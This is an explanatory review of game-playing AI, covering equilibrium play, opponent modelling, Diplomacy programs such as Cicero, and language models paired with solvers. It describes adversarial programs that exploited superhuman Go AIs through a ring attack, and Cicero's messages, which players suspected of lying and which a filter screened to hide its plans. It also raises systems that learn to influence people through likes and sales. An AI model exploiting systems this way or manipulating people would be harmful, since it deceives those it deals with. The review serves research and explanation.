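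Mistakes in the real world can also do serious damage. At a panel discussion reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a learning program steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider, where one error could send them into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver, who was also on the panel, said that the approach belongs "in areas where mistakes are small" and advised against trying it on nuclear arsenals.

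Real practice is slow as well. Silver and Sutton observe that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. For strategic skill, the strength of this brake depends on how often the contest takes place. If 1,000 hospitals each bargain once a year, a system that took part in every negotiation would need 1,000 years to complete a million. It could complete as many in one day on an online marketplace that handles a million negotiations daily.

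Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes likes, visits and sales. A system that learned from these would learn to influence people by practising on real people, and a company with enough customers could train one without a simulator. The lack of a faithful simulator is therefore least limiting where the aim is to win over large numbers of people in small ways.

Investors have backed the proposal heavily. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Three of the researchers who have since joined worked on AlphaStar (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Silver now has a commercial stake in his argument, much as Sandholm did after Libratus.

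### People as the hard part

A simulator of a negotiation has to reproduce what people say and how they respond. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with a very small negotiation. Two agents, each with private values for the items, had to divide books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human conversations and then practised against each other. When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the agents' messages drifted away from human language.

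This drift is expected given the scoring. The agents earned points for the deal they reached, so training favored English only as long as it helped them reach one. The researchers responded by freezing one agent as an imitation of a human, so that the other had to remain understandable to it. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm. Cicero's developers faced the same problem with moves as well as words, and kept self-play close to human play.

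But a frozen imitation is a simulated person, and a learner can exploit its peculiarities just as the Doom program exploited the monsters. How well the method works therefore depends on how closely the imitation matches people. Language models now provide much richer imitations than Lewis and colleagues had, and researchers have tested them in several ways.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as accurately as participants reproduced them two weeks later. It did worse in economic games involving trust and cooperation, where players' outcomes depend on each other. The comparable figure for those games, based on correlations, was about 66%.

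Language models predict groups better than individuals. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*) asked GPT-4 to predict the effects of treatments in 70 US survey experiments, and its predictions had a 0.85 correlation with the real effects. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of individual people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins' responses with the real people's in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. An accurate prediction of the average response is useful to an advertiser, but a union negotiator needs to predict how one particular hospital director will respond.

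People are also hard to simulate when they have to reason about each other. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets a bonus of 20 dollars, so the best request depends on how many steps ahead the other player thinks. Nearly all the models and prompting methods tested produced a different distribution of choices from the human one. Better models alone may not fix this, because a stronger reasoner could be worse at imitating an ordinary player.

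Training on human choices seems more promising. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. But most of these experiments were short tasks with a fixed set of options, and laboratory participants have less reason than trade ministers to mislead anyone trying to predict them.

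### Whether social simulators will become good enough

One reason for optimism is that a simulator doesn't need to reproduce a whole person. MuZero's model leaves out everything that doesn't affect the result, and a model of a hospital director may need to predict only which offers she would accept and which threats she would believe. Much of the learning could also come from records made for other purposes. Dreamer 4 was trained on 2,541 hours of video, and including the players' actions for only 100 of those hours gave most of the benefit of including them for all. A social model might similarly learn general behaviour from ordinary text and the effects of particular moves from a small set of recorded negotiations.

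The simulator might not have to be very accurate. A developer could train a negotiator against thousands of simulated directors, some stubborn, some timid and some badly informed. A trick that works on only one of them would then earn little reward, for much the same reason that randomness helped in Doom. Cicero offers some support for this view, because its model of how humans play was good enough for it to do well in real games with them, at least in fast ones.

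However, people respond to being predicted. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data can break down once a government bases policy on them, because people change their behaviour to suit the policy. Swift does not face this problem, because air behaves the same way after Swift has learned to fly through it. If a hospital adopts a negotiator that always gives way just before a strike, the union will find out and call more strikes, and the simulator that justified the tactic will be out of date. The continual learning that Silver and Sutton propose would help, but the negotiator could learn only as fast as new negotiations take place.

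The optimist also needs a way to find the simulator's mistakes. Swift's developers could fly the drone and measure how its real flight differed from the simulation. A company can train a sales system on simulated customers, try it on a sample of real ones, and check how much of the improvement remains. With thousands of results a day, it can keep correcting the simulator, so useful simulators of customers seem likely soon. In negotiations over nurses' pay, each hospital would produce one result a year, and that result would reflect local circumstances as well as the negotiator's skill.

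Leaders in a nuclear crisis are at the far end of this range. Nobody can start a crisis to test a prediction, and the records show what followed from the choices leaders made, not from the ones they rejected. Researchers can have language models act out a crisis as many times as they like, but more runs will not reveal a mistake that every run shares, such as a wrong assumption about when a frightened government backs down.

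## Playing the equilibrium or modelling the human opponent

A player can avoid the difficulty of simulating people by using a strategy that works without predicting them. In two-player poker, Libratus aimed for an equilibrium strategy, which does not depend on who the opponent is. The alternative is opponent modelling, which means predicting how a particular person or population will act and choosing actions that take advantage of that. Equilibrium play protects against a clever opponent, but it can miss easy gains against a weak one, and it offers little to a player who needs allies.

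### What equilibrium play guarantees

In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee whatever the opponent does and that the opponent can stop them from exceeding. The two strategies that achieve this form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who keeps to the equilibrium does no worse on average when the opponent leaves it.

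The game's value can favour one seat. In chess, White has an edge from moving first, and the order of betting matters in poker. But if one seat is worth 0.1 points per game, the other is worth −0.1, so an equilibrium player who alternates seats averages at least zero.

The argument fails when there is a third player. If Carol changes to a strategy that is worse for her, Ann may gain and Bob may lose along with Carol, even though he is playing his part of an equilibrium. In Diplomacy, for example, a player with no hope of winning can still decide which neighbour to ruin.

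Shared interests cause a different problem, because the players must choose the same equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who has learned one of these equilibria will crash into a driver who has learned the other. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that a complex game may have any number of such conventions, of which humans use only a few. Self-play can therefore produce a bad partner for humans even with unlimited computing power. Their clearest example is that programs inventing their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

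### Giving up some safety to exploit mistakes

Even where the guarantee holds, playing the equilibrium can earn less than exploiting an opponent's mistakes. Against Ann from the earlier example, who plays rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, Bob earns an average of 0.25 points a round by always playing paper but zero by playing the equilibrium. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes this difference as the gain that equilibrium play forfeits against a fixed, flawed opponent. But if Ann notices and switches to scissors, Bob loses a point every round he keeps playing paper.

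Bob can compromise by playing the equilibrium in two-thirds of the rounds, chosen at random, and paper in the rest. He can do better by never playing scissors, his worst option against Ann, while still sometimes playing rock to guard against her scissors.

| Bob's strategy | Average against Ann as she plays now | Average against Ann's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
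| The equilibrium two-thirds of the time, otherwise paper | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Rock a third of the time, paper two-thirds | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle two strategies are examples of safe exploitation, which means profiting from an opponent's mistakes while limiting the possible loss. They carry the same risk, but the second earns twice as much, so how a player departs from equilibrium matters as well as how far.

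In 2007, poker researchers introduced restricted Nash response, a general method for finding such compromises. The program solves a modified game in which a hidden coin toss makes the opponent follow the program's model of them with probability *p* and lets them play freely otherwise. At *p* = 0 the solution is an equilibrium, and at *p* = 1 it is the best response to the model. Bob should play the equilibrium if *p* is below two-thirds, drop scissors if it is between two-thirds and eight-ninths, and always play paper if it is higher. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that the method amounts to choosing the most profitable strategy whose worst possible loss stays under a limit.

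The limit is useful because models of opponents are often wrong. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes poker experiments suggesting that a pure best response is too fragile. Other opponents can exploit it, and so can the modelled opponent if the model is inaccurate.

Bob also needs time to discover Ann's habit. After 32 rounds, she will have played rock about 16 times, compared with about 11 for someone who plays each option equally often. That difference is only twice the typical variation from chance.

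A program can change its limit during a match, for instance by risking only what it has already gained, on average, from the opponent's mistakes. Its expected result over the whole match is then never a loss. This works in poker but not in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium player gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes and so has nothing to risk.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

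Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unexploitable strategy exists, but the game is far too large for anyone to compute it. An idealised form of self-play would approach that strategy. Go programs trained by self-play easily beat the best humans, so one might expect any remaining weaknesses to be too subtle to matter.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run the network on any position but not inspect its internal settings. The adversary practised first against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

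The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by steering KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary had the higher score. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but a simple ban on early passing stopped it.

The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. KataGo would form a ring of stones around a small enemy group and wrongly evaluate the ring as safe. The adversary then captured the ring and won. It beat the original KataGo in over 97% of games at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million continuations before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

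The adversary beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Defences have had only partial success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun adding hand-written examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

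| Defence | New attack | Continuations examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
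| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. KataGo's extra training stopped the original adversary completely, and the separately trained attacker in the table became almost harmless when the defender searched more. Defending against a known attack also took few resources. But small changes to the attack, which a human would handle as easily as the original, defeated the defender again. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that tests its blind spot.

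These attackers had advantages that a human opponent might lack. They could practise against a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, and the program did not learn from its defeats. If a company sells its negotiating software, its customers' rivals can buy a copy and practise against it in much the same way.

The Go results also change how much we can conclude from a victory over humans. A program trained to find Libratus's weaknesses would be a harder test than the professionals were. Libratus is probably less vulnerable to such a program than KataGo was, since its training method, counterfactual regret minimisation, is among the approaches that Tseng and colleagues say may be more robust. They also list training against a varied population, which AlphaStar's developers used. The matches Libratus and AlphaStar played against humans did not show that either could withstand a program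 trained to exploit it.

### Keeping a planner close to human play

A Diplomacy program needs allies as well as protection from enemies, so it has to choose moves that human players will understand and support. Programs that only imitate human games tend to play worse than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines imitation with planning in a method called piKL, which searches for valuable actions but penalizes departures from what a human would do.

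It measures the distance between its own probabilities and the human ones with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name). It then maximises its expected value minus λ times that distance, where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a simple form:

chance of an action ∝ (human chance of that action) × e<sup>value/λ</sup>

Suppose humans choose a familiar action 90% of the time and another action 10% of the time, and the program estimates the values of these actions as 0 and 1, respectively. The familiar action keeps a weight of 0.9, since e<sup>0</sup> is 1. The other action's weight depends on λ.

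| λ | Weight of the better action | Chance that the program picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.1 | 10%, the same as a human |
| 1 | 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 | 0.27 / (0.9 + 0.27) = 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46 | 5.46 / (0.9 + 5.46) = 86% |
| Close to 0 | Enormous | Almost 100% |

Because of the multiplication, the program also rarely picks actions that humans hardly ever take. If humans chose the better action once in 10,000 times, the program would pick it about 0.5% of the time at λ = 0.25. This keeps its behaviour understandable to allies, but also makes it less likely to invent moves such as Pluribus's unusual bets.

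In a real game, an action's value depends on what the other players do, so the program applies the formula to every player at once, samples their actions, updates its value estimates and repeats. Jacob and colleagues tested this in Diplomacy without negotiation, where players communicate only through their moves. With a fairly strong penalty, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation when all its opponents were imitators. With a weaker penalty, it beat ordinary planning at both predicting humans and winning. The opponents in these tests were other programs.

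### Diplomacy against people, without talking

Bakhtin and colleagues built on piKL to make Diplodocus, which they trained through self-play and tested against human players. When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it allows for a mix of people who stick closely to normal human play and people who rely more on calculation. It then chooses its own move with a very small λ, so it plays close to its best response to that mix.

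In the test, 62 people played 200 games, each with six humans and one program. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus and two comparison programs, DORA and BRBot, played 50 games each. DORA had learned from self-play alone, and BRBot had learned the best response to an imitation of human players. All four programs used the same neural network design.

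| Program | Average score against humans, with standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants | Average score against a mixture of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, closer to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low, less close to human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% |

DORA scored about what each player would get from an even split. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. DORA is a version of the algorithm that had reached superhuman strength in two-player Diplomacy, so it probably did poorly here because its play did not fit with that of the human players.

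The researchers acknowledge that the results do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The results also do not clearly distinguish its performance from BRBot's, which suggests that having some model of humans mattered more in this tournament than having the best one. The games against other programs, where Diplodocus led by about 10 points, are better evidence for its more careful method. Like Bob always playing paper, BRBot relies fully on one model of its opponents. The researchers think it overfitted that model, which made more blunders than real people do.

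Starting from human games isn't enough. Another program learned from human play and then trained by ordinary self-play, and it scored only 15% against the mixture of programs. Its play had drifted from human habits during training, much as the messages of Facebook's bargaining agents had drifted from English. Diplodocus avoided this because the penalty applied throughout training.

Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Cicero's planner also used piKL, with conversation added.

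### Where language models lose the thread

Diplodocus has separate parts for predicting people and for calculating a reply. A language model asked for its next move has to do both itself. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to find out which of the two goes wrong. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three mid-sized models whose internal activity they could inspect.

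In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The model sees the payoffs and all the earlier choices, but must estimate how often the opponent tends to play each letter. The researchers trained a simple statistical tool called a probe to read this estimate from the model's internal activity just before it chose. They also asked the model to state its estimate in words. The researchers call both estimates beliefs, a technical term here for information about something hidden in the game.

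The first weakness is in how the models form beliefs from what they observe. The probe usually recovered more accurate information than the models gave when asked, but even these internal estimates became less accurate when the task combined several steps, such as working out the opponent's habits separately for red and blue rounds. The models also reacted too little to new evidence as games went on.

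The link from belief to action was also weak. Once a player has estimated how often the opponent plays each action, choosing well takes only a little arithmetic. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, the player weights each of its own actions' payoffs by 0.7 and 0.3 and picks the action with the larger total. Doing this with the probe's estimates would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. Llama closed only about a third of the gap between random choice and the best possible result, although its internal activity held nearly all the information needed to close the rest. Llama also favoured the action labelled "A" for no strategic reason.

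The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it could have learned to compute them itself instead of reading them from the model. To check this, they gave an equally simple predictor the raw history and payoffs. It nearly matched the probe at estimating the opponent's habits, which takes little more than counting, but did no better than chance on harder quantities such as the equilibrium. The gap between belief and action also appeared when they used the models' stated estimates instead of the probe.

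A larger limitation is that the three models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. The researchers repeated some tests on stronger commercial models, whose internal activity they could not see. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, gave much more accurate estimates and mostly lost the preference for a particular letter. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, showed little gap between belief and action in games with two options. Acting on its stated estimates would have improved its result in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three options.

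The failures therefore seem to reflect a weakness of quick answers and of these particular models, and further progress could remove them. Some remain, however, since reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve results in tests with newly generated card games. The study also suggests a practical remedy, which is to have the language model estimate what the opponent will do and leave the arithmetic to a separate program.

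### Which advantage matters against people

Libratus beat professionals at two-player poker without modelling them. Modelling each opponent might have increased its winnings, but would also have given them something to exploit. Similarly, being hard to exploit matters more than knowing the opponent's habits in real contests that are close to zero-sum and have clear rules, such as some auctions, when the other side is skilled and can adapt. Such an opponent can change its habits as soon as someone profits from them.

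Modelling opponents matters more when they are slow to change and make mistakes, like Ann's, that equilibrium play does not punish. Advertisers and fraudsters deal with many such people.

Modelling the human opponent matters most when a player needs other people's agreement. A hospital and its nurses both lose from a long strike, so the hospital's negotiator has to know which offers the nurses would regard as fair. A strategy that is safe against the worst possible union could cause the strike both sides want to avoid. Most negotiations and alliances are like this, so the Diplomacy results are a better guide to them than the poker results.

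A negotiator who meets the other side only once cannot collect 32 rounds of evidence about them. A general model of how people behave may still help, and so may records of what the other side has said and done elsewhere, which a language model can read in large quantities. The less evidence the negotiator has about this particular opponent, the less they should rely on a prediction of what the opponent will do.

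A system that deals with many people needs to be hard to exploit as well as good at modelling them. If a company uses copies of one program to bargain with 10,000 suppliers, a supplier who finds a weakness can tell the others, as Go players did with the ring attack. Human buyers have weaknesses too, but these vary from one buyer to another.

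## Joining language models to game solvers and planners

A language model can read a supplier's email and write a polite refusal, but the mid-sized models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often failed to act on what they had worked out about an opponent. Solvers, which compute equilibrium strategies, and planners, which look ahead through the consequences of possible actions, are good at turning such estimates into good actions. But they can't read an email, so someone has to give them the players, actions and payoffs in a form they can use. Researchers have joined language models to these systems in several ways, which differ mainly in what the language model passes to the solver or planner.

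### One turn of Cicero

Cicero, the Diplomacy program, links its planner to its language model through "intents", which are sets of orders for Cicero and the player it is talking to. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, and both would gain by stopping. Cicero has just offered to call off the fight, and England replies.

Cicero first uses a neural network trained on human games to predict every player's likely orders from the board and the conversation. For each rival, it uses only the messages the two of them have exchanged, since a rival can't react to an offer it hasn't seen. The piKL method then shifts these predictions towards orders that would benefit the player giving them. Cicero therefore gives less weight to a promise that a player would gain by breaking, although it has no separate test for lying.

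Rivals may also have made plans with each other in private. Cicero allows for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of their orders and giving more weight to those in which the orders fit together. It then chooses its own orders, mostly for their expected value and slightly for how well they fit its conversations.

If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero, playing France, puts the chance of England withdrawing at 85%, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses to trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90%, so it keeps its armies in place and attacks with its fleet. If England demands that France also leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies there, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

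Cicero next turns its plan into intents. For its own side, it uses the orders it actually plans to give. For England, it picks whichever of England's reasonably likely orders is best for Cicero. The language model then writes a message to match. If the intent has Italy helping Cicero into Bulgaria, for example, the message might ask for that help. Human players don't label their messages with intents, so the developers trained another model to add the labels, using games in which players seemed to be telling the truth.

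Filters then discard bad messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and together caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intents, and one more estimates whether a message would hurt Cicero, for instance by warning a neighbour of a coming attack. Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message and submits its latest orders when the negotiation ends.

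The intents improved the messages. In 126 test positions, experts judged that 93% of the messages written from intents were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that saw neither the intents nor the board. They rated 37% of the messages written from intents as particularly good, compared with 21% of the other model's.

Cicero played 40 online games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. The complete system played every game, so the trial could not show how much of its high score came from the messages.

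### How much of Cicero's strength came from talking

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. Three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent their normal messages in a third of the games, only messages about specific moves in another third, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

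The quality of the messages made little difference. The best condition gained only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points) over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

However, copies of Cicero may have little need to talk, because they predict each other with the same networks and so may coordinate without words. People may turn on a neighbour who never answers, so a silent Cicero playing against humans would be a better test. Diplodocus, the earlier program for Diplomacy without negotiation, is similar to a silent Cicero. Its stronger version scored 27% against people, about the same as Cicero's 25.8%. The players and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that planning could account for most of Cicero's score.

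Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, well above the 14 or so it would have won if every seat had had an equal chance.

Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player gave the suggested order and had not already planned to. People and Cicero made such attempts in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, but Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9%.

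Some of this gap may come from distrust. The players knew that a machine was taking part and became good at identifying it. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although the researchers detected fewer broken promises from Cicero. Cicero's design may also have contributed, because it accounts for a message's effect on the current turn's orders but not on the relationship over the rest of the game.

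Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that in games between humans, players who discussed moves tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year. The correlation was 0.24, or about 6% of the variation, and players with good prospects may have more to discuss. Cicero's wins are therefore stronger evidence about planning around human players than about persuading them.

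### Writing a negotiation down as a game

Cicero's planner could rely on the rules of Diplomacy. An ordinary negotiation has no such rules, but a language model can propose some. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) describe a conversation as a formal game with players, strategies and payoffs. A solver computes how to play that game, and its answer guides what the language model writes. They tried this on scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. In all three, guided conversations were less exploitable and led to higher rewards than unguided ones.

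Suppose a hospital and a nurses' union can each be firm or soft, and a language model has written down these payoffs, with the hospital's first:

| | Union firm | Union soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital firm** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Hospital soft** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If the union is firm with probability *p*, the hospital's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) if it is firm and *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, if it is soft. The two are equal when *p* is one half. The union faces the same payoffs, so in the mixed equilibrium each side is firm half the time, and talks break down in a quarter of cases.

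If the language model had recorded a breakdown as −1 for each side instead of 0, the hospital's expected payoff from being firm would be 3 − 4*p*, and the solver's answer would fall to one third. In general, if each side's payoff from a breakdown is *b*, the answer is 1/(2 − *b*) for any *b* below 1.

| Recorded payoff from breakdown | How often each side is firm | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
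| 0.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −1 | 33% | 11% |
| −3 | 20% | 4% |

The solver's arithmetic is correct in every row, but only one row can fit the real dispute. If a breakdown is really worth 0 and the hospital follows the advice computed for −1, the union can exploit this by always being firm, which lowers the hospital's average from 1.5 to about 0.67. If a breakdown is really worth −1 and both sides follow the advice computed for 0, they break off talks too often, and each averages 1.25 instead of 1.67.

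Low exploitability wouldn't reveal either mistake, because exploitability measures play only in the game as written. The solver also can't determine which side should give way. The game has two other equilibria, in which one side is always firm and the other always soft, and each side prefers a different one.

### Strategies written in words

The labels "firm" and "soft" leave out most of what negotiators do. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write whole strategies as text. The method adapts fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the others' average play so far.

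The hospital might start with a strategy of making no new offer before the strike ballot. The union might respond by holding the ballot early, and the hospital's next strategy has to deal with that. In each round, the language model summarises every side's past strategies and then writes a new response to the summaries. After the last round, a summary of each side's strategies becomes that side's final strategy.

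Across 13 games and negotiations, this method did better than the alternatives the researchers tried, both on average and against opponents who adapted to exploit it. The language model replaces the solver, so the method needs no table of payoffs. But it loses the mathematical guarantee that average strategies in ordinary fictitious play approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, because a written summary is not an exact average and the model's response may not be the best one.

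### Turning a rule book into code

Where a rule book does exist, a language model can translate it into a program for a planner to search. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program needs. They find whose turn it is, list the legal actions, apply an action, show each player what they can see, and calculate the payoffs at the end. A game with hidden information also needs a function that proposes histories consistent with what a player has seen, including the hands the opponent might hold.

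The idea dates from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), which reports that world models written as code run 10,000 to a million times faster than asking a language model to predict each step. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) applied the idea to board and card games. The language model also writes rough estimates of how good a position is, and the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. On a set of newly invented board games, this method beat asking the language model directly for moves.

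The planner can avoid illegal moves and look far ahead only if the code is right. One natural check is whether the code predicts what happens in random games, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that code can pass this check and still not be good enough to play from. If a rule applies to one random move in 10,000, code that omits it still predicts the results of 99.99% of random moves correctly, but an opponent who knows the rule may be able to use it to win every game. A language model could translate the published rules of a fishing-licence auction into code, and a lawyer could check the result, but a trade dispute has no complete rule book to translate.

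### A poker solver as a tool

A language model can also call an existing solver. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested eight language models without a solver. The models played Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game with a six-card deck, and limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. Some models beat weaker programs, but all eight lost to programs based on counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Libratus.

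The models misjudged their cards, relied on rules of thumb and sometimes contradicted their own reasoning. GPT-4o chose to fold a king and a ten, which it rated as weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. A smaller model correctly reasoned that it should fold a bad hand, but then raised.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two ways. One version imitated about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning and then practised with rewards based on a solver's calculations. The other, ToolPoker, learned to call the solver during play, which gave it a recommended action and the odds.

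| Player | Chips against the equilibrium program, Leduc | Chips against the equilibrium program, limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without the tool | −34 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker (Qwen2.5-7B with the solver) | −3 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |

Each figure covers only 100 games. A player can win or lose 14 chips in a single Leduc game, so the difference between −3 and −8 means little. The general pattern is more reliable, since all eight plain models lost to the equilibrium program in both games.

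The solver supplies most of ToolPoker's skill. The language model has to call it correctly, follow its recommendations and explain the result. Dai and colleagues attribute the small remaining losses to occasional failed calls. The method can't help with pay negotiations until someone builds a solver for them.

### A language model that designs the planner

A language model may be able to build the planner too. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to repeatedly rewrite the code of a tree-search planner. The system ran and scored each version, then chose promising ones to change further. It kept the general search method separate from knowledge of particular games, so that the search method could not get credit for a better evaluation of chess positions, or the reverse.

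After five independent runs, the researchers compared the resulting planners with 15 established ones on more than 400 games, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. The most informative comparison is with PUCT, the search rule that AlphaZero used.

| Games | Number | Share in which the new planner ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used during development | 50 | 65% |
| Existing games held back for testing | 19 | 62% |
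| Newly generated games | 360 | 70% |
| Games with trained neural networks to guide the search | 17 | 53% |

The advantage held in unfamiliar games, which is good evidence that the method transfers, at least among games with complete rules. The advantage disappeared when neural networks guided both planners, where the 53% result was well within the margin of error.

Specialised programs remained much stronger than the new planners. Even against these programs' easiest settings, the planners scored only 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in small-board Go and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that better search makes good use of the available knowledge about a game but cannot replace missing knowledge.

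The language model also wrote code that guessed an opponent's hidden cards from their actions. In Leduc, adding this code raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 (an equilibrium strategy scores zero). An opponent can bluff to mislead such guesses, which is the usual risk of relying on a model of the opponent.

### Whether reasoning models still need a solver

Most of the models that lost at poker are now old. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on freshly generated card games that the models could not have memorised. The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 games. The strongest models earned the equilibrium value without a solver, while weaker models lost. More room to reason helped in all four model families tested, but the effect was statistically clear in only one.

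Reasoning models therefore seem able to play small games well without a solver. But a player can earn the equilibrium value and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock averages zero against an equilibrium opponent but loses to anyone who always plays paper. Each match in the tournament was a single deal and the models remembered nothing from earlier ones, so they could not learn an opponent's habits. The games were also short and far smaller than the poker that Libratus played.

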